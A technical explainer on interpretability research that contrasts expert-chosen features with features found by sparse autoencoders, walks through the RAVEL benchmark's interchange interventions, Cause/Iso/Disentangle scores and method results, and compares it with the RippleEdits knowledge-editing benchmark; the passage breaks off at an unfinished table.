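# Which concepts count as atomic in a language model: features chosen by experts and features found automatically

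## What features are and what atomic could mean

In research on how neural networks work, a feature is a part of a network's internal state that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the language of a text or the country a city is in. To describe a language model's state as a combination of features, researchers need a list of features. Some start with concepts that experts name in advance and look for each one inside the model. Others use an algorithm to find candidate features from the model's activity alone, then work out what they mean. The two lists often differ in which concepts are basic and which are compounds or fragments. This matters to anyone who wants to read or change one concept in a model separately from the rest.

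### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, each activation has 768 entries.

The usual assumption about how these numbers carry meaning is the linear representation hypothesis. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation is a weighted sum of directions:

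$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + a_3\mathbf{d}_3 + \dots$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The concepts may be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from concept strengths to activation has to be linear. Some of the evidence for this linearity comes from older work on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

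The hypothesis is less definite than the equation makes it look. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that claims of linearity are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of a feature and dataset. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already conceded in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. So the hypothesis alone cannot determine what the features are.

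A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A representation that gives each feature its own direction can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

For example, suppose an activation had only two numbers and the model had to store three concepts in it, with directions 120 degrees apart: France at $(1, 0)$, physics at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and cooking at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. We can read a concept's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and setting negative results to zero, as the common ReLU function does. A text about France alone gives the activation $(1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only France remains after the negative values are set to zero. A text about French physics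 gives $(0.5, 0.87)$, which reads as France 0.5, physics 0.5 and cooking 0, so the concepts are right but at half strength. A text about all three gives $(0, 0)$, the same activation as a text about none of them.

Superposition therefore works when few concepts occur at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small trained networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When many features occurred at once, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

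*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, or how the activation is composed, from linear accessibility, or how precisely the next layer can read each feature back. In the example, French physics is represented exactly but read back at half strength.

The vector $(0.5, 0.87)$ has length one, so it could itself be a fourth direction, called "French physics". With that direction added, the list describes the text with one active feature, while the original list needs two. There is no basis in the activation for preferring either description.

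### Why single neurons fell out of use

Only some individual neurons work as units, so researchers have had to search for directions, which they had first hoped to avoid. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. In the vision model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it must affect the behaviour associated with both.

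Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, because a model with more directions than neurons cannot give each direction its own neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) gives it as one hypothesised cause. There are probably others. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and they still got polysemantic neurons.

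Their explanation is a short calculation with four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two concepts.

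In some parts of a model, such as the residual stream, the question of what a neuron means does not arise. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to this vector and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. Researchers therefore study directions, which need not line up with any coordinate.

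The practice has settled, but researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a different confusion, between a component of the model and a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It helps to call the property a concept and reserve "feature" for the internal structure claimed to represent it.

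### Two ways to get a list of features

An expert-sourced feature begins with a named concept and labelled examples. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes the activation as input and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to fit the labels, and the trained $\mathbf{w}$ is the candidate direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained such probes to predict a word's first letter from a model's activation.

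A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers look for a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, and intervene on it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such methods, tests whether a method can find a separate feature for each attribute of a city, such as its country, language and continent. If a feature encodes the continent, overwriting its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that Parisians speak French.

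Discovered features come from an algorithm that sees no labels, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained to take activations apart and put them back together. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

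The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $m$ entries, one for each latent, as researchers call the items in the SAE's dictionary. The function $\sigma$, often a ReLU, keeps these values from going below zero and leaves most of them at zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximate copy of $\mathbf{x}$. The vectors $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. Apart from the offset, the decoder is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis. Training minimises

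$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. In the second, $S$ penalises descriptions that use many latents. Ideally $S$ would be the number of active latents, $L_0$, but a count provides no gradient for training, so a common substitute is the sum of the latents' values, $L_1$. Raising the coefficient $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents but makes the copy less accurate. Some designs add the last term, for instance to revive latents that have stopped activating.

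After training, researchers or another language model name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active and proposing a description. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied activates on Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script in the same way. Their dictionaries also contained a latent for strings in base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) that decode to ordinary text, a feature that experts would be unlikely to list.

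The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model uses the activation. Training therefore does not directly optimize for latents that match human concepts or change the output in a sensible way when switched off, so researchers have to test for these properties. The researcher also chooses $m$ and $\lambda$, which control how many latents there are and how sparsely they activate.

### Three senses of atomic

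Both camps would like features that do not divide further, but "atomic" can mean at least three things here.

A feature is semantically atomic if its meaning has no simpler parts. Elhage and colleagues rely on this intuition when they call "cat" and "car" features and "cat+car" a mixture. Semantic atomicity is stricter than monosemanticity, which only requires that a feature respond to one coherent concept. A latent for blue squares is monosemantic but not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". The semantic definition is problematic because it depends on human judgement. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features by human understanding, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might use a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

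A feature is causally atomic if an intervention can change it without changing the others. Huang and colleagues test for this. They grant that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, and they would treat a failure to separate them as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

The statistical sense asks whether a feature belongs to the shortest accurate description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to a friend by way of an SAE. Each active latent costs $B$ bits for its value and about $\log_2 D$ bits to say which of the $D$ entries it is, so a token costs at most roughly $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, that makes 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for the raw activation. (The comparison flatters the SAE a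 little, since its copy is imperfect.)

On this view, a compound should sometimes have its own entry. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%. By the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues, a description with two separate entries then takes 0.94 bits per token, and one with three entries (one concept alone, the other alone, both together) takes 0.95, so the two-entry description is slightly shorter. If the concepts occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-entry description takes only 0.69 bits, while the two-entry description still takes 0.94. Adding the compound lowers the average number of active entries per token in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.19 in the first and 0.12 in the second. A penalty on that number therefore favours the compound every time, whether or not it shortens the description.

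A latent can be atomic in one of the three senses but not in another. For example, a latent that activates on mentions of Albert Einstein is semantically a compound, and Leask and colleagues decomposed one such latent into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Statistically it may well be a unit, because those parts occur together under one name often enough that a single entry could represent them more compactly than several. Experiments are needed to find the causal units, which are the parts if the German part can be swapped for a French one without changing the physics, or the whole latent if Einstein can only be exchanged for another person.

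The Paris example also raises a problem of independence. "In France" and "in Europe" are different concepts, and an expert would list both. But the first entails the second, and a model need not store them so that each can change without the other.

### What a correct list would have to be

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured something similar, an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They did not take a position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

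SAE dictionaries depart from the ideal in several ways. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent from a smaller one with several narrower latents, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one has taken over its role. For example, a latent for "starts with S" activates on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. In composition, a dictionary combines concepts that could be separate, with one latent for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square".

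Each of these names implies that the undivided or unmerged concept was the real one. Someone who starts from the expert's list will say that the "starts with S" latent is faulty because it fails to fire on some words that start with S. Someone who starts from the dictionary can reply that the model may have no general feature for the letter S, and that the probe found a direction because it was trained on labels for that letter. Readability can't settle the disagreement, since people wrote the expert's list and chose the names for the dictionary's features. What evidence could show which list is right, or that neither is?

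## How RAVEL picks concepts and tests whether they are separate

Interventions provide one kind of evidence about whether a concept is causally atomic. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models, to compare interpretability methods. Its results also bear on the expert's list of concepts, because they indicate which ones can change alone in a given model. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *C²R* (2026) proposes a way of training SAEs and evaluates them with RAVEL's scores.

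### Who chose the concepts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, each with its own list of attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Continent, country, language, timezone, latitude, longitude |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Past tense, singular, definition, pronunciation |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, gender, country of birth, birth year, award year |
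| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Industry, work location, duty, gender bias |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Color, texture, size, biological category |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. For example, the *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists Seattle's continent as North America, country as the United States, language as English, latitude as 48, longitude as −122 and timezone as America/Los_Angeles.

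People wrote these lists. Huang and colleagues took entity types from existing datasets, kept those that could have thousands of instances, and collected the attribute values from online sources. They wanted attributes that relate to one another in different ways. A city's country entails its continent, but not the reverse. A city's timezone makes its country predictable without entailing it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either pair, but their answers are the same kind of number. A method could therefore confuse two attributes because one determines the other, because they tend to occur together, or because their answers look alike.

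Some attributes also identify the entity more precisely than others. The data has six continents and two textures (hard and soft), but 158 countries and 317 longitudes. Each of the 986 verbs has a different past tense, so the past tense is enough to identify the verb and all its other attributes.

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers. They used the model to select data only by filtering it, keeping the entities and prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. This left 800 cities, 600 laureates, 600 verbs, 400 objects and 400 occupations. They accepted latitudes and longitudes within two degrees of the correct value, and they checked open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, by hand. The model answers between 94% and 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, so a failed intervention is unlikely to mean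 that the model lacked the fact.

But the filter can't add an attribute to the list or merge two attributes into one. For example, if Llama2-7B grouped cities by fame, RAVEL would not show it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because researchers first hypothesise the variables and then search the network for them.

### Swapping an attribute between Paris and Tokyo

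RAVEL's basic operation is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. RAVEL tests a candidate feature for "continent" as follows.

1. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", which it completes with "Europe". Save the activation at the last token of "Paris" in the chosen layer.
2. Run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in the same layer.
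3. Convert both activations into features with a featurizer, which is a map from activations to a feature space and back. Replace the value of the continent feature for Paris with its value for Tokyo, leave everything else as it was, and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Run the base prompt again with the edited activation in place of the original, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read the next token.

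If the model now outputs "Asia", that is evidence that the feature encodes the continent. RAVEL then makes the same edit while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The output should still be "French". If it is "Japanese", the feature encodes the language as well as the continent.

The source prompt can ask about the city's continent or another attribute, or it can be a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the city. The base prompts range from plain sentences to records in JSON, a common data format, with and without worked examples. A feature that passes the test with all of these prompts is more likely to be tied to the city than to a particular wording of the question.

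Huang and colleagues take the new value from a real run because most values they could write into an activation never arise from any input. A model's reaction to such a value would reveal little about how it normally works. The interchange sets the feature to a value it takes on in practice, but combining Tokyo's continent with the rest of the Paris activation may still create an activation that no text produces.

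### The three scores

Let $A$ be the target attribute, $F$ the candidate feature, $E$ the base entity and $E'$ the source entity. Write $A_E$ for the correct value of $A$ for $E$, and $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the token that the model outputs on base prompt $x$ after $F$ takes its value from source prompt $x'$. When $x$ asks about the target attribute, the answer should change to that of the source entity. The Cause score is the proportion of test cases in which it does:

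$$\text{Cause}(A, F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

When a prompt $x^*$ asks about some other attribute $A^*$, the answer should stay as it was. The Iso score is the proportion of cases in which it does, averaged over all the other attributes in the list $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \in \mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\,\big]$$

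The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A, F) + \text{Iso}(A, F)\big]$$

With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, these definitions require the following answers.

| Prompt asks for Paris's | Answer if the target is continent | Answer if the target is country |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Europe |
| Country | France | Japan |
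| Language | French | French |
| Timezone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |

In the last column, the edited Paris is in Japan but still in Europe. RAVEL counts this as success, though one could argue that a city moved to Japan should move to Asia too.

Because the Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores, a useless feature can get a middling score. An intervention that changed nothing would have a Cause score near zero, but its Iso score would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, about 95% on the filtered data, so its Disentangle score would be about 48 out of 100. At the other extreme, Huang and colleagues report that a baseline that replaces the entire activation, regardless of the target, scores about 40.

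### How DAS and MDAS find a feature

RAVEL does not require a particular method for finding the feature. The most successful methods in the 2024 comparison build on distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS for concepts that do not line up with individual neurons.

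They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. For $p=0$, $q=1$, the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.60, so the network answers "false". For $p=1$, $q=1$, they are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so it answers "true".

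To test whether the first neuron stores $p$, we can copy its value from the second run into the first. If it did store $p$, the network would now answer "true", as if $p$ had become 1. Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false". Now suppose we first rotate the two neurons' values back by 20 degrees, so that the coordinates are $p$ and $q$. Copying the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". The network therefore represents $p$ and $q$ separately, but along directions that involve both neurons.

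DAS searches for such a rotation by gradient descent, so *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original method, an orthogonal matrix rotates the whole activation, and the first $k$ coordinates of the result are the feature. To save computation, Huang and colleagues learn only the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the edited activation is

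$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{W})\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{h}'$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ comes from the base prompt and $\mathbf{h}'$ from the source prompt. The first term removes the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace, and the second puts the source's part in its place.

For example, suppose activations have two entries, with Paris at $(4, -3)$ and Tokyo at $(3, 4)$, and the feature is the single vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of this vector with the activation is 0 for Paris and 5 for Tokyo. The edit adds the difference, 5, times the vector to the Paris activation, which gives $(4, -3) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1)$. This changes both entries, but the dot product with the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays at 5.

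DAS adjusts $\mathbf{W}$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x'),\; A_{E'}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired token after the edit. If the edited model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9, it is 0.11. The gradient passes back through the language model's layers, but training updates only $\mathbf{W}$, not the model's weights.

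This loss does not penalise side effects. A subspace that carried over everything about Tokyo would satisfy it as well as one that carried over only the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore developed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a term for each of the other attributes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A, x^*, x'),\; A^*_E\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \in \mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

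If the target is the continent, the loss has five extra terms, for country, language, latitude, longitude and timezone, each with a weight of one fifth. With these terms, an edit that makes the model complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese" raises the loss. MDAS needs the expert's list to define both the target attribute and the attributes that must stay fixed, and it trains on a smooth version of the quantity that RAVEL measures.

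The researcher also sets $k$, the number of dimensions in the feature, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a variant of DAS that learns this number. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama2-7B, and 512 or 2,048 gave the best results for most attributes. A feature that large could divide into smaller parts that nobody listed. Even a perfect Disentangle score would not rule this out, because it would show only that one can swap the feature without disturbing the other attributes on the list.

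RAVEL's scores do not measure whether a concept's subspace can be split into simpler parts. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation inside the subspace they had found for a concept. They began with a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs matched or both differed. DAS found a subspace for "the left pair matches" in which up to 99% of swaps had the predicted effect. Inside it, a search for the identity of the first object did no better than chance, at about 51%, so they could not split this subspace that way. They then examined BERT, an early language model from Google, after further training on whether one sentence entails another. A subspace there seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". It split almost perfectly into parts for the identities of the two words, with 97% of swaps working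 as predicted, so the apparent entailment feature was really the two word identities stored together.

### The other methods in the comparison

The remaining methods differ mainly in how much they use the expert's labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It does not show what those directions mean, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from them. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights towards zero, and the directions that kept a substantial weight became the feature for that attribute. They selected SAE latents in the same way.

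The adversarial probe, RLAP, uses attribute labels but no interventions. It looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) trains on interventions and works with individual neurons. It learns what fraction of each neuron's value to take from the source prompt, and these fractions move towards 0 or 1 during training. Multi-task DBM (MDBM) adds the Iso terms to DBM, as MDAS does to DAS.

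### The 2024 scores for Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, tried every layer, and reported the best. They tested generalisation in two ways. In the Entity setting, half of the entities are for training and the test uses others, with the same prompt templates. In the Context setting, the entities stay the same but the test uses new templates. These were the average Disentangle scores over the five entity types, out of 100:

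| Method | Entity | Context | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | Interventions, with Iso |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | Interventions |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | Interventions, with Iso |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | Interventions |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | Attribute labels |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | None |
| Replace the full activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | None |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | None |

Methods with more supervision generally scored higher, which did not surprise Huang and colleagues. They connect the weak results of PCA and SAEs to earlier findings that separate factors are hard to learn without supervision. An intervention that does nothing scores about 48. The SAE did no better than that overall, and even MDAS closed only about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

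Compared with DAS, MDAS raised the Iso half of the Disentangle score but lowered the Cause half. For cities in the Entity setting, Iso rose from 51.3 to 89.8 and Cause fell from 73.0 to 57.1. The difference was more extreme for the past tense of verbs. DAS changed the tense in 92.0% of cases but left the other attributes intact in only 11.9%, so in effect it swapped the whole verb. MDAS left the other attributes intact in 88.4% of cases but changed the tense in only 1.2%. Neither method found a separate feature for the past tense, though this isn't apparent from their Disentangle scores of 52 and 45.

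MDAS failed on some attributes for a different reason. It changed the birth year the model gave for laureates not seen in training in only 2.0% of cases, even though Llama2-7B answers questions about these birth years correctly. The subspace MDAS learned from some laureates did not carry over to others.

The results for the adversarial probe (RLAP) illustrate that reading a concept differs from controlling it. At layer 7, a linear probe predicted the continent of an unseen city with 96% accuracy. At layer 16, where Huang and colleagues intervened on cities, swapping the continent subspace found by RLAP changed the model's answer only 21% of the time.

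Two attributes can also look entangled at one layer and mostly separate at another. When MDAS was used to find features for a city's country, those from early layers did not work on unseen cities. The Cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onwards, but at layer 8 Iso was still about 0.5, so the edit disturbed other attributes about half the time. Iso reached 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

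### How much the SAE result proves

For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, four for each dimension of the activation. One pass through the data took about 100 seconds with activations computed in advance. The narrow choice of text should have helped each SAE specialise in the right entities, but the dictionary and the dataset were both small, so a low score is weak evidence about what a larger SAE would find.

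The selection of latents is a further limitation. The classifier trained on labels chose latents that help predict the continent, but the model may not use them to produce its answer, so a poor score could come from either the dictionary or the selection. For a city's language in the Entity setting, changing the chosen latents changed the answer in 5.0% of cases and left other attributes unchanged in 91.8%, so they had almost no effect. For a city's country, it changed the answer in 70.0% of cases but left other attributes unchanged in only 40.4%, so those latents also carried information about other attributes.

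A third problem, which Huang and colleagues themselves stress, is that an SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, so converting an activation into latents and back changes it even when nothing is swapped. The other methods use orthogonal transformations or the neurons themselves, so the conversion loses no information. The larger the SAE's reconstruction error, the less an intervention through it reflects the original model.

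### Attributes that stayed together

Two pairs of city attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS): country and language, and latitude and longitude. In each case, changing a feature for one attribute also changed the other. Language and continent could be separated. The methods have different objectives, so a peculiarity of one is unlikely to explain why the same pairs were hard to separate with all five.

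Continent and timezone were easier to separate. The features that DAS learned for other city attributes tended to change both, and swapping the continent feature changed the timezone 62% of the time. MDAS removed most of these effects. Part of the entanglement may come from the answer format, since most timezones in RAVEL begin with a continent name, as in "Asia/Tokyo". An edit that makes "Asia" more likely as the next token tends to change both answers, whatever the model stores about timezones.

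Huang and colleagues do not know in advance how separable the attributes in a given model are, so they treat a failure to separate them as information about the model. This is reasonable, but a low score may mean either that the model stores the attributes together or that the method missed a separation that exists. All five methods searched for a linear subspace at a single token in a single layer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers, and that models other than Llama2-7B may give different results.

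*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes one of these restrictions. It trains a second network to read a description such as "the country of a city", pick the tokens to intervene on, and construct the subspace. On Llama3-8B, a newer Meta model, its average Disentangle score was 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. But the subspaces it learned for latitude and longitude were still highly similar, which strengthens the case that their entanglement comes from the models rather than from the choice of token.

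For verbs, however, MDAS scored about 50 on Llama2-7B, no better than expected from chance edits, while HyperDAS reached about 96 on Llama3-8B. Taken at face value, these scores show that a better method and a newer model separated attributes that had seemed inseparable. But the best version of HyperDAS may read from one token of a name and write to another. Sun and colleagues reason that a method that has really located a concept should read it and set it in the same place. When they encouraged HyperDAS to treat both prompts alike, its score for verbs fell to about 63, although its score for cities rose slightly.

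Sun and colleagues worry more generally that a powerful supervised method may inject information into a model instead of uncovering what is there. HyperDAS could have learned to check which attribute the base prompt asks about and to intervene only when that was the target. It would then have scored well without locating any concept, so they hid the relevant part of the prompt to prevent this. Geiger and colleagues had examined a related risk by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed their task at chance. DAS could not make the interventions succeed more often than chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search through. Geiger and colleagues regard the experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure,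 but the result also means that success in a very wide layer is weaker evidence than success in a narrow one.

Huang and colleagues argue that RAVEL can favour the method that separates attributes most, assuming the methods are faithful to the model. The ranking depends on that assumption because, if Llama2-7B stores a city's country and language together, a method that separated them would score higher on RAVEL but describe the model less accurately.

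## When separating two concepts is the wrong goal

Suppose a model stores only the country of Paris and works out the continent from it in a later layer. If we replace France with Japan, the model will then compute "Asia". RAVEL requires the answer to stay "Europe", so the country feature gets a lower Iso score, even though the intervention found the right feature and the model used the new value consistently.

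### How much a country entails

The penalty applies only when the two cities in a swap are on different continents. If Paris's country is replaced with Rome's, a model that derives the continent from the country still outputs "Europe", as RAVEL requires.

The continent feature has the same problem. When the target is the continent, RAVEL requires the edited model to place Paris in Asia but still in France. If a layer holds only the country, it has no separate continent value to swap. A method can then change the country, which lowers the Iso score, or leave it alone, which lowers the Cause score. The low score reflects how the model works rather than a weakness of the method.

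However, the entailment isn't strict. French Guiana, for example, is part of France but lies in South America. The answers RAVEL requires for Paris (Japan, Europe, French, Europe/Paris) are also coherent, because they describe a French-speaking city in Europe that belongs to Japan. So the meanings of the words don't determine which answers should change together. For finding features, it matters whether the model computes one attribute from the other.

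### A benchmark where changes should spread

Researchers on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, use the opposite standard. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. In one of their examples, moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken in Rome and the country of the Colosseum. Huang and colleagues drew on RippleEdits when they chose entity types for RAVEL, but the two benchmarks require different answers after a similar change:

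| Question, after Paris's country becomes Japan | RAVEL | By the reasoning of RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|
| Country of Paris | Japan | Japan |
| Continent of Paris | Europe | Asia |
| Language of Paris | French | Japanese |
| Country of the Eiffel Tower | Not tested | Japan |

RippleEdits also requires some facts to stay fixed. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the other relations that depend on it. If a person's mother changes, for example, the siblings, aunts and uncles should change too, while relations outside the list should stay the same. RAVEL could adopt a similar rule and leave entailed attributes out of the Iso average.

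That rule would still rely on people to decide which concepts depend on which others. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's latent space, and notes that knowledge is distributed differently in models than in human understanding. A model could link two attributes that an expert considers independent, or fail to link two that an expert considers inseparable.

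It is hard to tell from the RippleEdits results which facts a model derives from others. Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had succeeded, using questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. After edits with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer, the largest version of GPT-2 gave the right answer for 26.5% of the facts that should have changed by logical implication, and for only 37.6% of the facts that should have stayed the same. If the model had stored each fact separately, the second figure should have been high. In the 200 failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model repeated its old answer only 27% of the time. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or avoided the question.

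The same study also tested prompts that began with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the model's weights. This beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. So the model can often infer the consequences of a fact in its prompt, although it may not use the same reasoning to recall the continent of a familiar city. Researchers are still working on the side effects of edits, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

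### How the score depends on the list

RAVEL averages Iso over the other attributes on its list, so adding or removing an attribute can change a feature's score even if the feature stays the same. For example, a country feature might have a Cause score of 1.0 but also always change the continent and the language. This example assumes that the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, that the two cities differ in every attribute, and that a swap changes a given attribute either always or never.

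| Other attributes on the list | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|
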